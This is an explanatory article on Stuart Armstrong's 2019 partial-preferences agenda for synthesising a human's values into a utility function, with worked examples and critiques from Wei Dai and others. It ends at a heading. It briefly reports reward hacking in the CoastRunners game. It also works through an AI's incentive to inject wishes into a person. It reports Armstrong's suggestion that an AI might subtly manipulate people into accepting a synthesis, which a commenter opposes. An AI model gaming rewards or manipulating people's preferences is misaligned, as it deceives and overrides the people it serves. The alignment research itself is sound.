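# Stuart Armstrong's partial preferences: human values defined inside mental models

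## Up to spring 2019: why Armstrong looked for preferences inside mental models

Partial preferences are the central idea in a theory of human values that Stuart Armstrong developed at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. A partial preference is a judgement that one situation is better than another, made inside a small mental model that Armstrong calls a partial model. The judgement has no definite meaning outside that model. On this theory, people have only partial preferences, not a complete ranking of possible worlds. Armstrong wanted to use the theory to work out what an AI should do when it acts for someone. The AI needs an account of what that person wants, and if the person has only partial preferences, somebody must decide how to build the rest. In June 2019 he published a plan for doing so.

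Armstrong wanted to build a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. Suppose Ana's utility function gives 10 to a life by the sea with long working hours and 7 to a life inland with free afternoons. A machine can use the function to choose which of the two to aim for, and to rank lives that nobody has ever asked Ana about. But the function must rank everything. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats having a single utility function and having complete preferences as the same assumption. Many people have no ranking of two lives like these.

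### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers write the reward function, the rule for what earns reward, and they often write it badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program learned to score highly by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course.

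Inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward function would explain a person's observed behaviour. This requires an assumption about how people choose actions based on what they want. Early methods assumed that people choose the best available action. Later ones allowed for noise by assuming that people choose each action with a probability that rises with its value, so they make small mistakes often and large ones rarely.

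Neither assumption is true. People's mistakes are systematic, and a program that treats mistakes as random noise will interpret a mistake someone makes every day as something they enjoy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a program cannot learn people's mistakes and goals together without further assumptions, even from a great deal of data.

### One walk home, five explanations

A woman could run home from work but always walks. In the paper's terms, she has a *reward function*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into action and contains all her rationality and biases. An explanation of her behaviour pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces walking. Here are five that fit, with invented numbers.

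| Explanation | Reward for walking | Reward for running | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes walking and is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher number |
| She dislikes walking and is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower number |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Walks, whatever the numbers |
| She would rather run, but tiredness wins | 2 | 5 | Takes 4 off running, then picks the higher |
| The fourth explanation with both signs reversed | −2 | −5 | Reverses the signs, takes 4 off running, then picks the higher |

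An AI that believed the first or the fifth explanation would help her to walk, while one that believed the second or the fourth would get her running. Watching her for another year would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all the explanations still fit. Their first theorem is that *any* reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the behaviour. They add, from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy an AI follows without knowing the true reward function, there is some reward function for which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

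When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The surprising half of the paper shows that this rule fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once the program contains a description of what the woman does, the first three explanations are very short. They need only reward her for doing that, punish her for it and have her seek punishment, or leave the reward out. The fourth also has to include the size of the tiredness penalty, how the penalty changes with the weather and the day of the week, and similar figures for every other bias she has. Their own example is anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate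 than for wine. A sensible account of those people has to include that difference too. The fourth and fifth explanations differ by only two minus signs, which is far too little for a preference for simplicity to decide between them.

Armstrong has accepted that the first half of this argument has much firmer formal support than the second. He and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations lie close to the minimum length, but they only conjecture that the sensible one does not. They support the conjecture with the complexity of human biases and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe. A sceptic can reply that her walking may really result from something like a wish and a weakness, in which case the sensible explanation could also be the shortest. Even then, adding minus signs to the sensible explanation would produce an opposite one that is almost as short.

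A more down-to-earth objection is that nobody is fooled by these explanations in practice. Armstrong had also made the argument in a forum post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, and when he reposted it, a reader offered a counterexample. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which seemed to rule out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong answered that ruling out any one reading is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that a vast number of others remain, and anyone who adds enough examples to exclude them all has in effect written the right answer by hand. The reader was also relying on his prior knowledge that stabbing oneself is bad, which he had not learned from the observation.

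Later work has mostly taken the result as given. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude from it that a method must either assume how goals produce behaviour or learn the connection from data. They learn it by training on behaviour whose true rewards they already know, and their method does well on simulated robot tasks, but nobody has such a dataset for a human life. Even in easier cases, behaviour doesn't fully reveal preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still improving and whose average shortfall against the best choices shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can learn that person's favourite action in each state but nothing about how they rank the others. For someone who is already an expert, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour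 determines the reward function only up to a known family of adjustments, however rich the data.

### Looking inside the head

People infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the same point to the data that developers now use to train AI systems, where a person who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim, or a misreading of the options.

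An appendix to the 2017 paper introduces the idea that Armstrong later developed. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, which the cards make unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, having estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may want Bob romantically and expect to lose, which would flatter him, having estimated her chances from his manner. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Now suppose that someone can read the procedure Alice is running. One version computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other computes it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. The two are easy to tell apart, provided that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" does stand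 for her chance of winning. Working out what such a symbol refers to is called the symbol grounding problem, and it is hard when the procedure is in a human brain, which has no labels.

Armstrong therefore defines a preference as a judgement that a person makes inside a mental model, whatever the person then does. If the woman walking home imagines herself running and thinks that it would be better, she has a partial preference for running. That is evidence for the fourth explanation in the table that no amount of watching her could have provided. The impossibility result does not rule out using such evidence, because it concerns what one can infer from behaviour, and a mental model is part of how the brain produces behaviour. Under this definition, two people could act alike in every circumstance and still have different preferences.

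Armstrong says explicitly that this definition is a normative assumption, meaning that we choose to count these features of the brain as preferences. He had just proved that some such choice is unavoidable. Because the definition is a choice, brain science alone could never show that it is right. The case for it has to rest on whether people would accept the results of using it.

### The first definition

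Armstrong gave the idea its first exact form in *Partial preferences and models*, a post that he had published by the end of March 2019. He describes every possible world by the values of *N* variables, and calls the set of worlds *X*. A partial model splits the description in two. The foreground variables, with values in a set *Y*, are the few features that the person is comparing. The background variables, with values in a set *Z*, are all the others. An operation written as + puts a foreground value *y* and a background value *z* together into a whole world, *y* + *z*. A partial preference is then a pair of foreground values, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻, with the judgement that

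for all *z* in *Z*, *y*⁺ + *z* is a better world than *y*⁻ + *z*.

His example is a person deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might contain present tiredness, future health and how a runner looks to passers-by, or just one variable, such as whether a monster with teeth is behind the person or whether a friend is waiting. The background contains the rest of the universe, including the number of deaths from malaria and the GDP of Sweden. The person has not checked Sweden's GDP and may be badly wrong about it, but any figure in the normal range would lead to the same choice.

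But if Sweden's GDP suddenly dropped to zero, something dreadful would have happened that might well change how fast a person wants to get home. So "for all *z* in *Z*" covers only the backgrounds that the person takes for granted, not every conceivable one. Suppose the person prefers to run, and Sweden's GDP is normally between 400 and 700 billion dollars. The partial preference ranks running above walking at 500 billion and at 600 billion. At zero, it neither ranks them nor treats them as equal, because the model doesn't cover that case.

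The formula leaves two further gaps. The same *z* appears on both sides, so the preference does not compare running at 500 billion with walking at 600 billion. The formula also includes only two foreground values, so it does not cover cycling. A utility function would need a number for each of these worlds, and whoever builds it would have to supply most of them.

Armstrong suspected that he was reinventing something and asked readers for search terms. One reader suggested the philosophical literature on *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold "other things being equal", a fair description of what *Z* does. Another asked whether the foreground was the set of direct causes of a decision. Armstrong replied that the two are nearly the same while the background stays normal, but that an extreme background can reverse a decision, for example if someone is filming the choice and billions in bets depend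 on it. He replaced this definition in July 2019 because it could not express "the more people smile, the better the world is".

### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment a person is using one partial model, or perhaps none. Someone absorbed in writing an email is making no judgement about music or politics, but a question would prompt one at once. To collect these dormant judgements, Armstrong proposed one-step hypotheticals in a post called *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A one-step hypothetical is a short imagined prompt that makes a person form a model and judge within it. The prompt could be a friend's question or something on a television in the background. The person only has to think the answer, not say it aloud.

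The prompt can describe something strange, such as the discovery of a tribe of living Neanderthals who might deserve human rights, and Armstrong wants to know what people would think on first hearing it. But the prompt must be short, and it must be the first of its kind in a given period, which might be a week. A person asked a long series of questions learns which considerations to attend to and can form a new preference. An AI questioner that will later be rewarded for satisfying the preferences it finds also has a reason to steer the person towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

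Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone to price a small violin. With unlimited imaginary questions, put at different times and in different words, the prices scatter around an average of about 5.5. They also vary systematically with the time of day and with whether the questioner truthfully mentions that the violin is handmade. An actual questioner gets one question, perhaps two, before the person's attitude to the violin shifts and taints the later answers. So the AI has to estimate most of the answers from what it knows about how this person prices things in general. A commenter, tailcalled, questioned whether the later answers are really the tainted ones, since people usually suppose that longer thought improves an opinion. This is a good question, because favouring first reactions over considered views, as Armstrong's rule does, is another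 normative choice.

Armstrong raised another weakness himself. Someone who wants apples today may wrongly believe they will want apples tomorrow. Questions asked at a single moment cannot reveal this error, and he took this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

Armstrong excludes all answers that people give under drugs, brain surgery or coercion, because such methods can get a person to endorse almost anything. (People may still have preferences *about* such situations, as long as they form them in ordinary ones.) This exclusion also needs an assumption, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether an intervention was coercive. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, and a different button from then on. The intervention could be coercive surgery, or it could have freed the agent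 from tiresome social obligations, and the behaviour would be identical.

Even a small chance that an injected wish counts as a person's real preference can be enough to make an AI inject it. Suppose an AI can serve a person's real goal to a value of 5 by leaving the person alone, or it can inject a new wish and satisfy that to a value of 10, while the real goal slips to 4.9. If the AI gives a 5 per cent chance to the theory that the injected wish is what the person "really" wanted in that condition, injecting has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.9, or about 5.16. That is more than 5, so the AI injects the wish. The figures are invented, but the formula is from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and it shows why Armstrong wanted to exclude such answers by definition.

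### Tea or coffee

Short questions can also create preferences, the futurist Alexey Turchin argued to Armstrong. Before anyone asks whether he wants tea or coffee, Turchin wrote, he has no model of the choice and no preference. When asked, he makes up a model on the spot, such as one of a large coffee and a small tea, and chooses within it. A different wording would have produced a different model. Turchin's objection was that Armstrong had moved the difficulty from "values" to "mental models" and then assumed that the models were stable and already existed in the brain.

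Armstrong replied that the person might well have tastes that decide between tea and coffee, a general liking for pleasure that is relevant to the choice, and meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) about how to handle such choices. He left the question of where the models are in the brain to the part of his plan that deals with symbol grounding. Turchin had asked a similar question under the post on one-step hypotheticals, namely whether they reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person later rationalises. Armstrong set aside the worry about rationalising, because nobody would actually ask anyone all these questions. He responded to the rest in an addendum to the post, where he wrote that the answer is "a bit of both". He expected answers to hypotheticals to contradict one another more often than answers to everyday questions do. But he did not expect them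 to be random, and how the answers vary with the wording is itself information about the person.

This works fairly well for tea and coffee, where the answer draws on years of drinking both. It works less well for the Neanderthals, where the answer may depend mostly on the wording. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a perfectly rational person who is forced to choose between options they cannot compare gives inconsistent answers and looks irrational. An AI could then try to correct a mistake the person never made. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further than Turchin and treats preferences in general as products of experience and social life, which people partly infer from their own conduct. Armstrong could accept much of that, since he never assumed that there was a finished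 set of preferences to find. But in spring 2019 he had no reason to count the model with the large coffee and the small tea ahead of one in which the cups are the same size, when both come from a short first question.

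## June 2019: the plan for building one utility function from the fragments

Armstrong's June 2019 agenda describes how an AI could turn one person's partial preferences into a utility function. He called this process the synthesis and its result U_H, the utility function of a human H at roughly one moment. That September he explained the plan at length in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He said the work has two parts, finding the judgements inside a person's mental models and combining them. People tended to argue with him about the combining, because they could picture doing it differently. He thought finding the judgements mattered more, because it determines what there is to combine.

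### What the symbols refer to

A machine can't act on "I wish I was rich" without a way to determine what "rich" refers to. Armstrong tests symbol grounding by prediction. Suppose a researcher guesses that a certain pattern of neural firing stands for hunger. If people usually eat soon after the pattern occurs, the guess is good. If the pattern occurs only when they are having sex, an example Armstrong gave in the interview, the guess is terrible, and one related to sex would be better. A researcher could cheat by choosing an internal variable so elaborate that it matches the outside world by construction. Armstrong calls this "symbol grounding overfitting", and he did not yet have a precise rule against it.

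Prediction alone cannot distinguish between things that always occur together. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and cannot tell whether the word means a rabbit or a set of rabbit parts. Armstrong argues that this ambiguity rarely matters for his purposes. Each concept has a web of connotations, the other concepts that normally go with it in human experience. Partial preferences are mostly about normal experience, where a preference about rabbits and a preference about sets of rabbit parts lead to the same actions.

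The web is also useful when a concept stops being coherent. For example, a preference for "natural" products makes little sense in a world of advanced manufacturing. But people who use the word usually assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and an AI can apply those three ideas much more widely.

Getting an AI to read mental models at all is harder. In his *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argued that people understand one another's minds by instinct, cannot easily explain how, and so would have to build the ability into an AI deliberately. A commenter replied that the same argument applies to recognising pictures of cats, where general learning methods beat anything people design by hand. Armstrong was willing to believe that such methods would work for minds too, given the right training data. But they would not settle what people want in situations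 nobody has thought about.

### From one alley to all possible worlds

A person who avoids a dark alley for fear of a mugging has compared only two situations, but the utility function U_H has to rank every possible world. A function that matched this person's judgement about the alley and was arbitrary everywhere else would fit the evidence but be useless. The synthesis therefore groups partial preferences that have similar connotations, then generalises each group. The fear of a mugging might become a dislike of pain, violence, violation and theft in all possible worlds. Armstrong calls this a full preference. It ranks every world, but by a single criterion, so it doesn't cover values such as music or friendship.

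Armstrong expected ordinary machine learning to group the preferences. Some of the labels could come from the person's own meta-preferences. For example, anyone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and an algorithm could use that idea to sort their other preferences.

Extending people's preferences to other worlds involves more guesswork the further those worlds are from ordinary life. In the interview, Armstrong imagined someone breeding a subspecies of humans who strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. People's horror of slavery developed in response to coercion, in a world where what people want is fairly close to what they enjoy. Armstrong therefore reduces the weight of judgements about extreme situations. He also gives ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative value of their own, so that an AI has a mild reason to avoid them. The futuristic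 world of *Star Trek* counts as ordinary, because its characters face choices that a present-day audience understands.

Armstrong assumes this reduction, though the person may feel quite certain about willing slaves. The synthesis also overrides people when they have their facts wrong. If H wants to date someone because H falsely believes it will bring happiness and respect, the wishes for happiness and respect go into U_H and the AI steers H away from the date.

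### A hundred people smiling

Preferences still conflict after they have been extended. Armstrong's basic method is to put them on a common scale, weight each by how strongly the person feels it, and add them up. He expected this to produce compromises on its own, because very few preferences are exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

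In August 2019 Armstrong worked through a small case with 100 people, in which the possible worlds differ only in how many of them, *n*, are smiling. The human, H, thinks that more smiles are always better, but also that it is creepy when 95 or more people smile. Armstrong turns the first preference into the utility 2*n* − 100, and the second into 2 × min(94 − *n*, 0), which is zero up to 94 smiles and falls by 2 with each additional smile.

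These numbers aren't yet comparable, because multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves its ranking of the worlds unchanged. Armstrong uses what he calls mean-max normalisation: he divides each utility by the gap between its best world and the average over all worlds. For the first preference the best world scores 100 and the average is 0, so he divides by 100. For the second the best score is 0 and the average over the 101 worlds is −42/101, so he divides by 42/101, or about 0.42. The normalised utilities are

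*n*/50 − 1 and (101/21) × min(94 − *n*, 0).

With equal weights, they add up as follows.

| People smiling | More smiles are better | 95 or more is creepy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 94 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 95 | 0.90 | −4.81 | −3.91 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −28.86 | −27.86 |

The best world has 94 smiles, and this result barely depends on the weights. If the first preference has weight 1 and the second has weight *w*, each smile beyond 94 adds 1/50 to the utility and subtracts *w* × 101/21. These balance when *w* is 21/5050, or about 0.004, and all the worlds from 94 smiles up then tie. Above that weight, the optimum stays at 94. Below it, the optimum jumps to 100, so an AI would fill the world with smiles only if H cared about creepiness some 240 times less than about smiles.

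Armstrong chose this normalisation partly because it favours preferences that rule out only a few worlds, which can prevail at a lower weight than preferences for only those few. If both preferences are reversed, so that smiles are bad but a crowd of 95 or more is good, the optimum at equal weights is 0 smiles. The preference for crowds needs a weight of about 1.93 to change the outcome, and the optimum is then for all 100 people to smile.

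The result depends heavily on the choice of scale, which in turn depends on which worlds are on the list. If the list stopped at 95 smiles, the average creepiness would be far smaller, the divisor would shrink from 0.42 to about 0.02, and the penalty for the 95th smile would rise from 4.8 to 96, even though H's feelings had not changed. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had failed to find a normalisation with all the formal properties one would want. He also regarded the example as practice in the arithmetic. A proper synthesis would involve asking why H likes smiles (perhaps because they show happiness) and why universal smiling is creepy (perhaps because something unnatural must be causing it).

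### Being generous and reading books

Armstrong distinguishes preferences about the world from identity preferences, which concern the kind of person he is. He values reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction. If adding these two preferences led him to work on only one of them, he would accept that, since he would be working where he could do the most good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but these are identity preferences, and he would complain if adding them meant he never read again. Wanting to understand black holes is also an identity preference, while wanting some human to understand them is a preference about the world.

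For identity preferences Armstrong proposed a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest of the scores. Write *G* for how well a life satisfies the wish to be generous and *R* for the wish to read. With equal weights the combined value is

(*G*·e^(−*G*) + *R*·e^(−*R*)) / (e^(−*G*) + e^(−*R*)).

A life that scores 5 on both wishes gets 5. One that scores 6 and 4 gets about 4.2, and one that scores 10 and 0 gets almost nothing, although all three have the same sum. An AI that maximises this value therefore has to satisfy both wishes at least partly.

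The smooth minimum requires each identity preference to have a natural zero. Adding 3 to every reading score doesn't affect which life has the highest sum, but it can change which of the two scores is lower. Armstrong would take the zero from the person's idea of the status quo. He was willing to let a disowned preference about the world drop to a weight of zero, but he hesitated to delete part of someone's identity, so he suggested shifting the zero point of a disowned identity preference to make it count for less.

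Both formulas are meant to be provisional. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong wrote that the AI should copy how people actually trade off their preferences, in many situations and at many levels of satisfaction, and then fit a general rule to the results. He cited the political philosopher Brian Barry, who compared trading equity against efficiency to an economist's account of swapping grapes for potatoes. This is difficult for a case like a life without reading, because the AI would have to get the exchange rate from someone who has never lived that way.

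### Preferences about preferences

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana wants the cake in front of her with a weight of 4 and wants to stay thin with a weight of 3. She would eat the cake. But Ana also thinks she should give more weight to her long-term wishes. This is a meta-preference, and the synthesis uses it to adjust the weights of her ordinary preferences. If it is strong enough to multiply the weight of staying thin by 1.5, that weight becomes 4.5 and she skips the cake. If she holds it only weakly and the multiplier is 1.1, the weight becomes 3.3 and she still eats the cake. So a meta-preference can change the weight of an ordinary preference without changing the outcome. Armstrong wanted to prevent a faint preference for meeting some formal standard from overriding a person's love for somebody.

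The order is strict, and each meta-preference may refer only to those below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reader's response, summarises the procedure as sorting the preferences by level and combining them from the top down, updating the method after each level. Without an order, the calculation might never finish. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so a rule that favours simple preferences would strengthen it, which would strengthen the rule. "I want complexity in my values" would weaken itself, because it is also a simple preference.

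Some people also have views about the synthesis itself, such as a philosopher who wants higher-level preferences to count for more. Armstrong lets these views change the method, with two limits. The default method must first combine the views, even if people holding them reject that method, so that there is always an answer. And the views may affect how the synthesis proceeds but not dictate its result, so "give simple preferences extra weight" is acceptable but "U_H should be simple" is not. Armstrong is wary of simplicity because, as he explains in an earlier post, *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a synthesis that is too simple could lose most of what people value, while one that is not simple enough is only a little inefficient.

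The scheme cannot satisfy one meta-preference. Many people would reject any account of their values that came from a machine, because it came from a machine. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had no way to include this, since such a person would always prefer a synthesis that nobody had carried out. He suggested involving people in the construction, and also that if U_H seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more, and proposed letting people change their U_H when they felt like it. That seems the better answer, though it gives up some of the stability that Armstrong wanted from a utility function.

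### Why a utility function, and why a messy one

Armstrong agreed that human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but he wanted to build one anyway, mainly for stability. Suppose a person would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse. After going around once or twice, they will notice that this is ridiculous and stop. Where they stop depends on which dessert they encountered first. Armstrong expected people to gain more control over their own minds, and he expected the same pressure to make all their preferences consistent, with the result depending on accidents like the order of the desserts. He preferred to choose a good end point now. His other reason was that a utility function is easier than other kinds of goal to move from one agent or situation to another. He also thought that the form excluded little. For example, a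 strict rule-follower's morality becomes a utility function that gives 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any.

The argument from stability depends on the prediction that people's values will soon settle permanently. Someone who expects them to keep changing for centuries has less reason to choose an end point, and may see the changes as an improvement.

U_H would not be elegant, and Armstrong thought looking for elegance was dangerous. A person can easily reach the reflective equilibrium many philosophers hope for, in which their preferences and meta-preferences all agree, by revising away almost all of their preferences. He imagined a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each successive self extends its compassion a little further and sees this as progress, until one values insects as much as people, and the next values rocks as much as people and removes the people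 because they damage mountains. So Armstrong aimed for a merely adequate result that stays close to where the person started. U_H corrects H's factual errors, but if H is cruel, U_H is cruel too. He left the question of how to handle such cruelty when combining several people's utilities outside the agenda and took it up separately in *Combining individual preference utility functions*.

### Keeping disasters out

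The main protection against a terrible U_H is that it includes all of H's preferences. A clumsy combination of preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth might imply that everyone should die, but U_H also includes H's strong preference against everyone dying. Armstrong added that the future's resources are vast and most preferences have diminishing returns, so satisfying a minor preference will at some point be the most efficient way to gain more value. He also wanted people to check the finished U_H against a few criteria from outside the synthesis.

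No real AI could compute U_H exactly, since the definition involves millions of judgements that the person never makes. Armstrong argued that even a poor approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. If an AI considered ending all human contact because relationships can be painful, any of us could see that this conflicts with what people want, and so could a very intelligent AI. A commenter pointed out that if a separate procedure computes U_H and hands it to the AI, the AI's intelligence cannot correct a bad procedure. Armstrong replied that he would give the AI the definition of U_H along with valid ways to approximate it, so the AI would apply its intelligence to the approximation. That protects against a bad approximation but not a bad definition, for which he relied on the protections above and said that more research was needed. He had written that his greatest fear about an earlier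 sketch was that it would turn out to be a series of patches that stopped when he could think of no more.

Armstrong gave the agenda an over 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. The second figure is easier to defend. For example, a low-impact AI has to classify a nuclear war as a large event and switching on an orange light as a small one. No physical measure separates them, so the AI needs a little of U_H, the part that almost everyone shares.

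### Which systems are conscious?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, criticized the extension step in a comment on the agenda. He wrote that he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to extend that preference to all possible worlds, because he cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having such experiences. He did not see how standard machine learning could tell either. People try to settle such questions by doing philosophy, and Dai wanted to understand what they are doing when they do it, then perhaps teach it to an AI. This subject is called metaphilosophy, and he had published an essay on it, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, in February 2019.

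Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to the task "at all". He thought that the problem was one of symbol grounding and should be solved using the web of connotations. But these connotations reliably occur together only in ordinary experience. Among people and dogs, conscious experience goes along with having a brain, flinching from injury and seeking comfort. A strange physical system may have some of these features and lack others, so the connotations support several answers. Choosing among them is the philosophical problem that Dai started with. Under the rule about extreme situations, the AI would at least be wary of creating such systems, but the rule doesn't cover how to treat one that already exists.

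Dai pressed the point in another discussion, under a post where Armstrong had sketched the synthesis. The philosopher William MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, and Dai asked whether an AI that extracted his meta-preferences would therefore have to learn philosophy from him. Armstrong answered that one could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied with a method, though the synthesis as designed would more likely produce something he could understand the reasons for but would find badly put together. Armstrong considered that adequate, but it is an odd way to satisfy someone whose strongest wish is to get the philosophy right.

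### If there is a moral truth

In the same discussion, Dai objected that the scheme takes a side in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Armstrong constructs U_H because he doubts that there is anything to discover, while moral realists hold that there are moral truths whatever anyone prefers. Dai wrote that if the realists are right and only total pleasure matters, an AI that followed Armstrong's compromise might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to what matters, which would be a terrible outcome. He was uncertain about metaethics and did not want a plan that depended on one answer.

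Armstrong replied that he didn't oppose realism in principle and would defer to anyone who had a specific theory and compelling reasons for it, but that realism seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on the subject. Dai had listed positions in metaethics, three of them versions of realism or relativism. Armstrong expected the synthesis to reflect one of the three if it was true, another only in part, and the last "maybe very partially". If he found strong evidence for either of the last two, he would add it to the synthesis by hand or tell people about it, which would bring it in indirectly. He was content to add some realist assumptions because he saw this as a small shift among adequate outcomes.

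In that last reply, Armstrong assumes what Dai was questioning, because he uses people's current preferences to judge whether an outcome is adequate. A world that gives 2 per cent of its resources to maximising pleasure and one that gives 4 per cent may be equally acceptable under those preferences. But if total pleasure is all that matters, the second world is about twice as good, and both waste nearly all their resources.

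Dai's deeper worry was that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy well. He thought many people have terrible meta-preferences, which the scheme would use. He would have preferred that global coordination remove the competitive pressure to build such an AI early. Armstrong said that for people with terrible meta-preferences he would give ordinary preferences more weight, and that he was working on the problem of meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant. Another commenter partly defended Armstrong, arguing that people must at some point hand over to a procedure they have specified in advance, and that his was not obviously far from the best available.

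Armstrong conceded much of the worry about lock-in. He could preserve some kinds of moral learning under a fixed U_H. For example, a person who wants whatever political system makes humanity flourish can discover that it is anarchism and change sides without changing their basic values. But in the interview he said that this did not capture everything even he meant by moral improvement, and that he could not yet distinguish continued improvement from mere drift in values. Dai returns to the question in a more recent interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, where he discusses whether metaphilosophy has to come before people can trust AI with decisions about the long-run future.

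## July to autumn 2019: new definitions and a new rule for combining preferences

The June agenda described the synthesis mostly in words. Over the next four months, Armstrong tried to carry it out for an imaginary agent simple enough that he could do the calculations by hand, and published each part as he finished it. As he worked, he changed both his definition of partial preferences and his method for combining them.

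### From two values to a whole ranking

The first definition compares only two foreground values, so it suits "I'd rather run than walk" but not "the more people smile, the better the world is". Ranking three smiles above two takes one partial preference, and ranking two above one takes another. With 100 people, it would take 100 partial preferences to record what someone with this preference experiences as one simple thought.

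In *Toy model piece #1*, published on 29 July 2019, Armstrong therefore redefined a partial preference as a *preorder*. This is a ranking, written ≤, in which every world ranks at least as high as itself, and in which *w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ and *w*₂ ≤ *w*₃ together imply *w*₁ ≤ *w*₃. It can leave pairs of worlds uncompared. Write *w*(*n*, *v*) for a world with *n* people smiling, where *v* stands for everything else about it. The preference for smiles is then

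*w*(*n*, *v*) ≤ *w*(*m*, *v*′) exactly when *v* = *v*′ and *n* ≤ *m*.

This preference ranks three smiles in a peaceful world above two smiles in the same world, but it doesn't compare either of them with a world at war. The worlds that share a background form a chain, and Armstrong spaces the utilities in each chain evenly around zero. If a chain has *s* steps from bottom to top, the world *k* steps up gets 2*k* − *s*. The worlds in a chain of four get −3, −1, 1 and 3. In the chain from 0 to 100 smiles, the world with *n* smiles gets 2*n* − 100, as in the August example. The even spacing is a default, because the person has only said which worlds are better, not by how much. Any world that the preference doesn't cover gets 0.

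Some preorders branch. For example, someone may prefer coffee to both tea and juice but have no view on tea against juice. Armstrong makes the utility gaps between neighbouring worlds as even as possible by minimising the sum of their squares. He does this while keeping the order, an average utility of zero and an average gap of two. Coffee gets 4/3, and tea and juice get −2/3 each. A preorder can also go round in a circle, as in his example of someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. All the cities in the circle get the same utility.

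### The change that makes a world worse

By September Armstrong thought that preorders allowed far too many structures, since the branching ones needed this optimisation before they gave any utilities. His third definition describes a partial preference by the change that makes a world worse. Let *W* be the finite set of all possible worlds, each with its whole history, and let *X* be some of them. A map *l* takes each world *x* in *X* to a world *l*(*x*), and never takes two worlds to the same one. The preference is that

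for all *x* in *X*, *x* is better than *l*(*x*).

If someone would rather have a chocolate ice cream than a kick in the groin, *l* replaces the ice cream with the kick. If someone thinks that more people are better, *l* removes one person, and applying it repeatedly leads from a full world to an empty one. Each world has at most one world directly above it and one directly below, so the chains cannot branch and the utilities can be found by counting steps. In a chain of *m* worlds, each step down lowers utility by 1/(*m* − 1), so the top world is exactly 1 above the bottom. Worlds in a circle still have equal utility. The coffee drinker now has two partial preferences, one for coffee over tea and one for coffee over juice.

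The new definition includes the original one as a special case but drops its hidden assumption that any foreground value can be combined with any background. A population of 10²⁰, for example, makes sense for a civilisation that spans the stars but not for an idyllic village. With the map, the person only needs to be able to imagine one person fewer in whichever world they are thinking about.

The scaling is harder to defend. If the village has room for 1,000 people, each extra villager is worth 1/1,000, while each extra citizen of the star-spanning civilisation is worth 10⁻²⁰. Someone who simply thinks more people are better probably doesn't mean that a villager counts 10¹⁷ times as much as a citizen of that civilisation. Armstrong treated the scaling as provisional, and at this stage he did not compare one chain with another.

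### The relic at Notre-Dame

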